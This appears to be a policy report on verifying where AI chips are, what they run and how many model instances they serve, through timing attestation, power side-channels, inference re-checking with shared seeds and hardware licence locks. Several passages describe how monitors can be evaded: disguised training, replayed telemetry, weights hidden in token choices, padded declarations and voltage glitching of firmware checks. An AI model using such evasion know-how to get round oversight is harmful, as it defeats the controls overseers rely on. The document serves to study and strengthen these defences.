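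One check a day for five years uses about 1,800 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, measuring each chip's fingerprints before it leaves the factory would take nearly 12 hours.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, consider a customer who has rented a GPU and wants to check the provider's claims about it. The customer has no access to Nvidia's keys, so Alpay and Alpay measure how long each processor on the GPU takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. They store a summary of these times with evidence about the network, in a form that makes later changes detectable.

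In their first location test, a rented machine that was supposed to be in Sofia measured round-trip times to 30 reference points around the world. The nearest of these only showed that the machine was within 3,168 kilometres. Of the 11 candidate sites in the test, the times ruled out nine, including New York, Mumbai and Singapore. They couldn't rule out Sofia or Reykjavik. (Alpay and Alpay describe this as rejecting nine of 11 false sites, but their list of 11 includes the true one.)

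Measuring in the other direction, from a large public network of small measuring devices called RIPE Atlas, gave much better results. For a rented B200, 169 of the devices got a reply. One reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position and was discarded. Measurements from the others placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false sites. For an older V100, the error was 270 kilometres, again with all 11 ruled out. The B200 result was more accurate because the nearest device was closer. A reply in 0.79 milliseconds put the B200 within 79 kilometres of one device, while the nearest useful measurement for the V100 only put it within 298 kilometres.

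These tests show that public equipment can place a cooperative machine in the right region at almost no cost, but not that it could catch a smuggler. The replies in the B200 test came from a network port on the server rather than from the GPU, so they locate the GPU only if it is attached to that server. Alpay and Alpay argue that the memory timings solve this, because a stand-in near the landmark couldn't reproduce them. But their identification test compared two different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, and they rely on earlier research to claim that chips of the same model differ enough to tell apart. They also acknowledge that an owner can refuse to run the test or cut the power.

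### Inspections, cameras and return requests

Timing works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. If a chip disappears between the factory and the data centre, timing can't find it and can only show later that the chip never replied. Avellar and Grunewald compare timing with five other ways of checking a chip's location that the United States could put in place in about a year. The ratings in the table are their own judgements.

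| Method | What happens | Effectiveness | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Forge the documents |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and compare serial numbers | High | Stage a display of fake equipment |
| Fixed cameras | An auditor watches a live feed from the server rooms | Medium | Replace the feed with synthetic video |
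| Directed walkthrough | Staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them to go | Medium | The same, but in real time |
| Random return request | The owner has a day or two to hand over a particular chip | High | Send a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number |
| Timed replies | Landmark servers measure how quickly the chip answers | High | Add delay, use faster lines or take over a landmark |

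An inspector who visits in person can still be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and the men had replaced them with dummies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works. A signed reply from a running chip would be better evidence of this than a sticker.

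Random return requests are a cheap alternative. The US government would pick serial numbers from a register and ask the owner to send those chips to an embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would have to use an established courier, so that it couldn't easily post a chip from somewhere else. If an owner had moved 5 per cent of its chips to China, 60 random requests would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. If it had moved only 1 per cent, the government would need about 300 requests for the same chance. Owners already replace chips that fail, so removing one from a server isn't unusual. Staff at an American research centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs each year.

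Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timed replies continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This makes sense because the methods fail in different ways. A smuggler who fooled inspectors with dummy servers would still need working chips near the landmark, or their keys, to reply in time.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has a product that does part of this. It announced optional software for monitoring GPUs in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA (2026), a small program called an agent runs on each server and sends measurements to a service that Nvidia operates. The measurements cover power, temperature, memory errors, how busy each GPU is, the state of the links between GPUs, and the installed drivers and firmware. The owner can see the whole fleet on one screen or group it by physical or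 cloud location.

These measurements are mostly useful for finding faults. To locate a GPU, the software uses the delay between it and servers that Nvidia runs. An Nvidia official said the result is about as precise as other internet-based location services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). That is often enough to identify the country but not the building.

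The software can also verify a GPU's identity using the chip's built-in key, but according to NVIDIA's installation guide, this feature works only on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and later ones. On the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the agent runs without it. An auditor checking those chips would have to trust the agent's reports, and the agent runs on a machine the owner controls.

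Fleet Intelligence could do little against smuggling as long as installation was voluntary. Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software is supposed to let them prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia also said that it would keep checking customer sites after delivery.

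The announcement came shortly before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress about how the company's chips had reached China. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalty for ignoring it will be. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a customer that ignored it. That would matter a great deal to a growing neocloud, but it would have little effect on a company that had already resold its chips and closed.

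Nvidia says that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Asianet Newsable reports that the company expects its neocloud partners to have eight gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, or around four million GPUs at about two kilowatts each. Even if every covered GPU belonged to one of these partners, the software would cover only about 2.5 per cent of that fleet. Some of the partners are American, so the new requirement won't extend the software to all the remaining GPUs. As announced, it also doesn't apply to other buyers abroad, such as companies and universities that run their own servers.

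### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) said the bill would make manufacturers build location technology into their chips before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

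Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists the bill's main provisions as the panel passed it. The Commerce Department would have to require location verification for advanced chips, manufacturers would have to report credible information about chips going to forbidden users, and the department would study further safeguards. None of these provisions requires a kill switch, which would let someone turn a chip off remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

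The committee's text doesn't prescribe a method either. Avellar and Grunewald quote it as requiring techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which could include timed replies. The version now before Congress also accepts inventory monitoring, so a manufacturer might satisfy the law with good records and audits, depending on how the Commerce Department interprets it.

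By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the act needed to go into the final version. The bill still had to pass, but Eastland points out that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

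Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly not feasible. That is harder to argue now that Nvidia requires some of its own customers to use a tracking product. Avellar and Grunewald add that somebody has already built a rudimentary version of timed replies for the H100. The objection is still partly right, because neither of the 2026 experiments tested its method against an owner who was trying to cheat, and no one has published a test on nearly as many chips as the act would cover.

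Sellers also worry about the burden on honest customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with an office in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the US remote-access rule and related measures had added another layer of compliance for customers there who had already passed background checks. But he was willing to use Fleet Intelligence, which is free, if it helped his customers get approval. A location check might reduce the burden if officials accepted it in place of some paperwork.

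### China's suspicion of backdoors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained *backdoors*, hidden features that would let an outsider control a chip or bypass its security. American proposals for tracking chips had given the regulator a reason to ask. A Chinese buyer may reasonably wonder whether a chip that can report its location to the United States can also send other information or be shut down remotely.

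Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that Nvidia has strongly denied that its chips have backdoors. Nvidia also designed Fleet Intelligence with this suspicion in mind. Customers install the agent themselves, anyone can read its source code, and Jacobs reports that the software can't disable a GPU or change how it behaves.

Timing a reply requires little access to a chip. The chip receives a random number and returns a signature, neither of which contains anything about the customer's data or gives the timing server any control over the chip. IAPS presents the method as a way for owners to make claims that others can check, rather than as a way for outsiders to monitor them. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily each GPU is working, and sends it to an American company. A government that objected to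 sharing that data could still accept timing alone, from servers it helped to run.

This reply won't satisfy everyone, because a buyer can read the agent's code but not the proprietary firmware that protects the chip's secret key. The 2024 IAPS report also discusses "region locking", in which a chip would slow down or stop if it couldn't prove its location. Chinese officials who have read this know that some supporters of location checks see them as a first step. Fingerprints like those of Tee and Happel might help, because both sides could measure a chip before it was shipped and neither would need to trust the other's keys. But this would first require a fingerprinting method that nobody could speed up or simulate.

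### From a known location to a number of instances

Even if an authority knows exactly where every chip on its list is, the number of instances of a model is still an open question, because inference doesn't have to happen near the people who use it. Confining a model to one approved site would hardly limit its users and wouldn't directly limit its instances.

Timed replies also show only the minimum number of chips at a site, while an authority that wants to limit instances needs to know the maximum. If 10,000 chips answer, the site has at least 10,000, but it may also have unlisted chips, which won't answer. Inspectors could search for these chips or check the site's power supply, since a chip can't run without electricity.

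One planned data-centre campus, for example, is on the Indonesian island of Batam, close to Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore could therefore confirm within a millisecond or so that a chip was in the area, but it might not be able to distinguish Indonesia from Singapore or Johor. Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale* reports that the campus, which belongs to the neocloud Firmus, should grow to 360 megawatts and up to 170,000 Nvidia GPUs, or 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. NDTV Profit's *What Are AI Neoclouds* gives 132 megawatts and more than 62,000 GPUs for another company's project in New Zealand, which is almost the same power per GPU.

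Epoch AI's figures for power per chip imply that a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs draws about 125 kilowatts. If all 360 megawatts went to such racks, the campus could run 2,880 of them. But it also has to power cooling, storage and networks. Including these, the site uses 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, or about 152 kilowatts per rack, which is enough power for about 2,360 racks.

Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 imply about 11,400 instances per rack at chatbot speed with contexts of 8,000 tokens, so the campus could run about 27 million instances. With 25,000-token contexts it could run about 8 million, and with 128,000-token contexts about 700,000. The 27 million instances would send out about 30 gigabits of text per second, which a single optical fibre can easily carry. This one campus could therefore serve a large part of the world's chatbot users, and knowing its location to the metre would not prevent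 that.

The power supply sets only a loose ceiling. An operator can fit more chips under the same supply by running each one below full power. The type of chip matters even more. NDTV Profit reports that the Batam campus will also have chips from the newer Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said this platform produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 generation. Claims like this usually describe a favourable case, but if it held for Kimi K2.6, the same 360 megawatts could run several hundred million instances. An authority would have to know which chips were using the power before it could use megawatts to set a useful cap.

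Small errors in measuring power also matter at this scale. If an inspector could account for the campus's electricity to within 1 per cent, the unaccounted-for 3.6 megawatts could power about 24 racks, with the same allowance for cooling. An operator could hide roughly 270,000 instances on those racks, nearly six times as many as would fit under the threshold in the US remote-access rule.

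## Proving what a chip is running

An authority might know where every chip in a data centre is and how much power the site draws, but not whether the chips are serving the approved model, serving a different one or training a new one. A hardware limit on one model works only if outsiders can find out what the chips are running. A *verifier* (whoever does the checking) can look for physical signs of the work, or have the operator declare the work and then test the declaration.

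### Signs of work from outside

In training, chips run the model on some examples, work backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and then update the weights. Inference involves only the first step, so the two use power, memory and network links differently. Cloud companies already record much of this use for billing and maintenance. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, have picked out AI training from such records with 95 per cent accuracy in clouds whose operators cooperated. But as of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested them on operators who disguised their work.

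In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of GPU. They then devised 20 families of methods for disguising training, such as mixing it with inference or padding it with idle time, and tested the classifier on each family after showing it examples of only the others. It remained accurate on most families, but its accuracy on the hardest ones ranged from 43 to 87 per cent.

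These results also assume that the operator can't forge the readings. Software that the operator controls currently collects them, and it could replay readings recorded during honest operation while the chips did something else. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared et al., 2026) looks for timing and memory measurements that would still be informative if neither the server nor the chip could be trusted.

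A verifier can also use its own sensor. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other programs. From five seconds of current, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. It also detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises they tried. In the fourth, they trained only a low-rank adapter and surrounded each update with decoy inference. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, until they added a rule based on the brief dip in power when the weights update. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

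Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 doing permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. In a day-long test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among stretches of inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

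The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because it has to come from the operator's own chips. An operator who ran some training during the recording could, without setting off any alarm, leave the monitor unable to detect training. In one case, it was enough to mix 18 windows of training, totaling a minute and a half, with 340 windows of permitted work. Kimpson also used only one GPU and a small model, and did not adjust the disguises to beat the detector.

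Putting a probe on every chip would mean installing and guarding a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a building's power supply could detect AI training instead. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs. Small test models trained with this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to learn the same amount.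 All of the power data came from a simulation, so the method still needs to be tested at a real data centre.

This is good progress on detecting training, but limiting instances requires knowing which model is doing inference. Rahman and Tajdari mention a system called WAVE that tells families of inference work apart with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but reading the much more detailed counters it needs makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Kimpson's approach could in principle detect that the wrong model is running, but Kimpson tested it only on hidden training. Two fine-tuned versions of one model would be especially hard to distinguish, because they do the same arithmetic on different numbers.

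Network traffic contains more detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers network taps, which copy data as it passes between servers. At 100 gigabytes per second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Links between individual chips carry even more data and are harder to tap. Nobody yet knows how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

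### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues also propose having the chips themselves keep a signed record of their work. Attestation covers only the software that a chip starts with, and *workload certificates* would extend it to what the chip then does. They depend on *secure boot*, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, and would work roughly like this:

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and the users' data will be. The code it loads is part of the declaration.
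2. The approved system software compares the declaration with the code and with how data moves while the job runs. Alternatively, it logs this information for the verifier to test later on protected hardware.
3. The chip signs a certificate linking the results to their source. For inference, this would state that a particular model produced these outputs from these inputs.
4. The chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that the operator can't edit, so that the operator can't quietly throw some away.

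The last step matters most for a limit. A thousand valid certificates for the approved model don't show that the chip did nothing else.

A large model runs on many chips, and an operator could slip in a few that lacked the approved software. Those chips could exchange data or send instructions without recording them. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip should require a certificate, signed by the verifier, from every other chip before working with it. Alternatively, the processor in charge of the group could list all its members in the certificate, which would reveal an extra or missing chip. Encryption or repeated challenges would then make it hard to swap a chip after the first check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design that puts a separate processor beside each AI chip. These processors authenticate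 one another and combine their reports into a single statement about the whole cluster.

A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software, but the full scheme has two hard problems. First, an operator could load the weights of a second model and declare them to be a customer's documents, and the system software would have to notice that the chip was multiplying by them. Second, the chips themselves may not be secure. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

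### Re-running a sample

A verifier who doesn't trust the operator's chips can repeat some of the declared work on other machines. Baker and colleagues describe a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips in a room that both sides guard. The verifier supplies the chips and makes sure nobody tampers with them. The operator controls what leaves the room, letting out a verdict but not the weights.

For inference, the operator would keep a record of every prompt and reply. It would have to give the verifier a fixed copy of the record, or a hash of it, before learning which entries the verifier will check. The verifier would then choose entries at random, run the declared model on the prompts and compare the replies. If one recorded reply in a thousand were false, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one false reply about 95 per cent of the time.

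Checking a reply takes less computing than writing it, because the verifier already has the whole text. The model can process it all in parallel, as it does a prompt, and calculate what it would have written at each position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of this process at three to five times that of generation. Checking 1 per cent of a service's output would therefore take about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the computing the service used.

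Keeping prompts creates a privacy problem, since they may include medical records or government secrets, and some AI companies let customers ask them to store nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small customers, among other remedies. Re-running also tests only the work the operator declared, so an accurate record could still leave out half of what a chip did that day.

### Why one prompt can give two answers

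Re-running is complicated because a model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even with no deliberate randomness. Chips round off their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

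Real chips keep more digits, but a model does billions of additions per token. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests are in the batch. In some mixture-of-experts models, those requests can also affect which experts handle a token. Most of the resulting differences are too small to matter, but occasionally two tokens are almost tied and a rounding error determines which is chosen. Every later token is then computed from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same large model, with random sampling turned off, gave 80 different replies.

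Baker and colleagues think operators could remove this variation entirely. Operators would do the arithmetic in whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, and use the same rounding rules as the verifier. They would also let the verifier re-run whole batches instead of single requests. This is most practical when both sides use the same hardware and software. A service like Claude, which runs on chips from three companies, would need a test that tolerates small differences.

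### Checking tokens with a shared seed

Chatbots also choose tokens partly at random. Suppose a model is about to write either "glad" or "happy". If the verifier knows only the probabilities, it has to accept either word, so an operator could choose between them for its own reasons.

The method Karvonen and colleagues developed removes most of this freedom. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Many serving programs add one of these numbers to the model's score for each possible token and pick the highest total:

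total = model's score + temperature × random number

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If it is 1, and the model scores "glad" at 5.0 and "happy" at 4.6, adding random numbers of 0.3 and 0.9 gives totals of 5.3 and 5.5, so the model should write "happy". A verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers. On a different chip, it might calculate totals of 5.31 and 5.49, but "happy" would still have the higher total. If the operator's reply contained "glad", the verifier would record a gap of 0.18, which is more than rounding would usually explain. The operator must commit to the seed beforehand, or it could try seeds until it found one that would produce the text it wanted.

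Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98 per cent of an honest operator's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. When they secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, the method distinguished its output from honest output almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Compression of the KV cache to 8 bits was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

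Detecting secret compression matters for a hardware limit because an operator who declared 16-bit weights but served a 4-bit version could use the spare capacity for something else.

Small changes were harder to catch on mixed hardware. When the honest replies came from both A100s and H200s, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. With matching hardware and software, it could detect the change within a few thousand tokens. Changing how the test combined its measurements also helped.

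Karvonen and colleagues also compared short summaries of the model's internal calculations and detected 4-bit compression after two tokens. But these summaries show only that the declared model processed the text. An operator could generate the text with a small model and then run it through the declared model, which takes a fraction of the computation needed to generate it there. Checking the tokens against a seed would expose this.

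### Weights hidden in replies

The same test can help guard weights that are supposed to stay in one building. Someone who controls a server could hide a copy of the weights in ordinary replies, for example by writing "glad" for a 0 and "happy" for a 1. If the seed allows only one of the two words, a reply that uses the other is evidence of tampering.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much an attacker could still hide. They studied four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 per cent of what was possible without it. They report a false alarm rate of below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. They estimate that an attacker stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day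 would need more than 200 days instead of one.

The attacker could send out more hidden data through a busier service. If the 0.5 per cent limit also held for Kimi K2.6, the attacker could use hidden messages to extract the model's weights from a site with 100 GB200 racks in about a week.

A patient attacker might change so few tokens that no single reply looks suspicious. Raising an alarm at every mismatched token doesn't work, because honest servers produce them too. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of honest replies, depending on the model. Its method therefore combines evidence across replies. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after each reply. The score rises when a reply contains mismatches that rounding rarely causes, and can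 fall when it doesn't. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If honest replies keep behaving as they did during calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 replies for each attack. The monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and never raised a false alarm. They also tested the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues, set to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. That version missed all of these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream.

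Attackers who know the seed are harder to catch, because they can change only tokens that were nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught all such attacks at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 replies, even at 0.03 bits per token. An operator who breaks an agreement on its own servers would normally know the seed, so this is the relevant case for a treaty.

At 0.03 bits per token, one rack would need about ten years to leak Kimi K2.6's weights, but 100 racks would need about 38 days. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, which a rack produces in a fraction of a second. If an attacker on the server could reach the key to a sealed model, the key could leak long before the weights did, and anyone with the encrypted file could then use it to decrypt the model.

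### Accounting for chip-hours

Seeds and re-running can confirm the work that an operator declares. To find undeclared work, a verifier can add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. This is *compute accounting*. One version, as Baker and colleagues describe it, uses the formula

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation),

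where *utilisation* is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work.

Suppose a facility has 100 GB200 racks, or 7,200 chips. In a week it has about 1.21 million chip-hours. The operator declares that Kimi K2.6 wrote 14 trillion tokens and read eight times as many. Re-running a sample confirms the model and the replies. (The facility is invented, but the figures for the chips and the model come from Epoch AI's estimates.)

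Writing one token and reading the eight that go with it takes about 1.08 trillion operations. A chip can do at most 36 quintillion operations an hour, so at 60 per cent utilisation it can write 20 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the declared work accounts for 700,000 chip-hours and leaves about 510,000 unexplained.

But the verifier doesn't know that utilisation was 60 per cent. Baker and colleagues note that it can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the verifier assumes too low a figure, an efficient operator can finish the declared work early and use the remaining time for undeclared work. A cautious verifier therefore assumes the highest plausible figure, say 75 per cent. The declared tokens then account for only 560,000 chip-hours, leaving more than half the total, 650,000, unaccounted for.

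An entirely honest operator could produce this result:

| Where the 650,000 chip-hours went | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Chips achieved 52.5 per cent utilisation, not 75 | 240,000 |
| Chips stood idle so that they could handle peaks in demand | 360,000 |
| Repairs, restarts and other interruptions | 50,000 |

A dishonest operator could submit the same declaration. If its chips actually reached 75 per cent, it could use the leftover time to run about 770,000 secret instances around the clock, each at 35 tokens per second. The declared tokens are equivalent to only about 660,000 instances running at that rate.

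The verifier can narrow the gap. Idle time is probably the easiest part to check, because an idle chip draws current very differently from a busy one. When Kimpson fitted a monitor only to readings from a chip generating tokens, it signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a network tap might be used to fill a cluster's memory with data and then retrieve it. If the verifier filled the memory of idle chips with random numbers in this way, the chips would have no room for a model. Together, such checks could account for most of the 410,000 chip-hours in the last two rows.

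For the remaining 240,000, the verifier could run the declared service on a trusted rack of the same type and measure its speed. If this showed that the operator's chips could have run at most 5 per cent faster than they did, only about 38,000 chip-hours would be unexplained. That is still enough to run 33,000 instances on about three racks.

An operator who wants to hide work has reasons to appear inefficient. Very fast replies lower a system's total output, so an operator could declare that its customers pay for speed while actually running large batches. To check this, Baker and colleagues suggest asking customers to confirm how quickly they receive replies.

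The operator could also exaggerate the declared work. It might list one reply many times, add pointless calculations to its code or have the model write text that a cheaper program could predict. It could also reuse stored KV caches but declare every token as freshly computed. DeepSeek reused caches for 56 per cent of the tokens read. In the example, an operator who reused them as often but declared no reuse would exaggerate its arithmetic by more than half. To prevent this, the verifier would need to look for duplicates, inspect the code and find out which caches the operator kept.

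### From tokens to agents

If all of these checks worked, the verifier could establish that Kimi K2.6 wrote 14 trillion tokens during the week and that the facility had little time for anything else. That would be enough to enforce a limit on total tokens from a named model. It would not establish the number of instances, which depends on how fast each one ran. The average output would be about 23 million tokens per second, which implies an average of about 2.9 million instances at 8 tokens per second each, 660,000 at 35, or 31,000 at 750. To determine the number, the verifier would need trustworthy times for each reply, or certificates that recorded how many instances were in the batch at every step.

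Even a perfect count of instances wouldn't give the number of agents. The program that manages an agent's requests often runs on the customer's computer, and the chips receive only a series of texts. Re-running a request gives the same tokens whether it came from an agent that had been working all day or one that had just started.

A verifier could try to group requests that repeat the same conversation, but sub-agents start with fresh contexts, and unrelated agents may begin with identical instructions. Gateways and programs run by the operator's customers may keep session records that connect the requests, but to rely on those records, the verifier would have to check the gateways and the customers' computers as well as the chips.

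## Chips that refuse work beyond a limit

An authority that can't check everything a data centre does might prefer chips that stop by themselves after a fixed amount of work. The chatbot company could run what it liked in Malaysia until its chips reached the limit, and would then need permission to continue. Engineers have proposed several ways to build such a limit, some much harder to remove than others.

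### Licence, meter and throttle

The general idea is offline licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues break down into three parts. A licence sets how much work a chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the count reaches the limit.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware:

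1. The owner sends the chip's ID number to a regulator and asks for a licence.
2. The regulator creates a small file with the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance in *clock cycles*, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key.
3. The chip checks the signature and the ID. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that the owner can't use a licence twice.
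4. The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner can't rewrite. It then works normally, subtracting clock cycles from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it has another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in about a week. Petrie estimated that a robust version would take six months to develop, because the H100 already seems to have the necessary security features. But those features don't withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. A common attack is to load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Owners could also stockpile licences. To prevent this, a regulator could issue new licences only after receiving signed proof from the chip that it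 had used its earlier ones.

A 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues proposed using counters already in the chips. According to Ansari, an H100 counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and the data on its links, among other things. Extra logic would compare these counts with a maximum set by the licence. When the licence ran out, the GPU would fall back to 1 per cent of its performance instead of stopping. At that level, a GB200 rack could still run about 114 instances of Kimi K2.6 at chatbot speed, and 100 unlicensed racks could together match the output of one licensed rack. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against cheating, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

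### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the limit into the chip's circuits in thousands of places. A *security block* in each place would control a small but essential part of the chip, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that routes data.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it lets through. If the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations go wrong. An old licence can't be reused because the block generates a new number each time.

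The design relies on continuing permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, so a whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. The blocks hold only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal.

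Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against voltage manipulation and similar attacks. Having thousands of blocks also doesn't protect against a weakness they all share. Someone who stole the authoriser's private key, or found a flaw in the signature scheme, could unlock every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests putting several types of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography and compares part of a long stored secret with the licence.

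Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. This is sensible for stopping large training runs, but a design that meets it could still let someone unlock 1,000 GB200s, enough for about 158,000 instances.

### A separate processor that checks the work

The separate processor that Petrie and colleagues would add to certify a chip's work could also enforce a cap. They call it a *guarantee processor*, and would place it between the AI chip and the outside world and seal both inside an enclosure that detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss ways to build this. One is to replace the network card, which handles data going between the chip's server and the rest of the data centre. A cap would work roughly like this:

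1. The guarantee processor reads the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and some of what is in its memory.
2. It keeps a signed record of how many operations went into each result. When the result goes to another chip, the record goes with it, so that the processors can add up the work without counting any of it twice.
3. It compares the total with a rule, such as a maximum number of operations for a particular model.
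4. If the next step would break the rule, it blocks the data.
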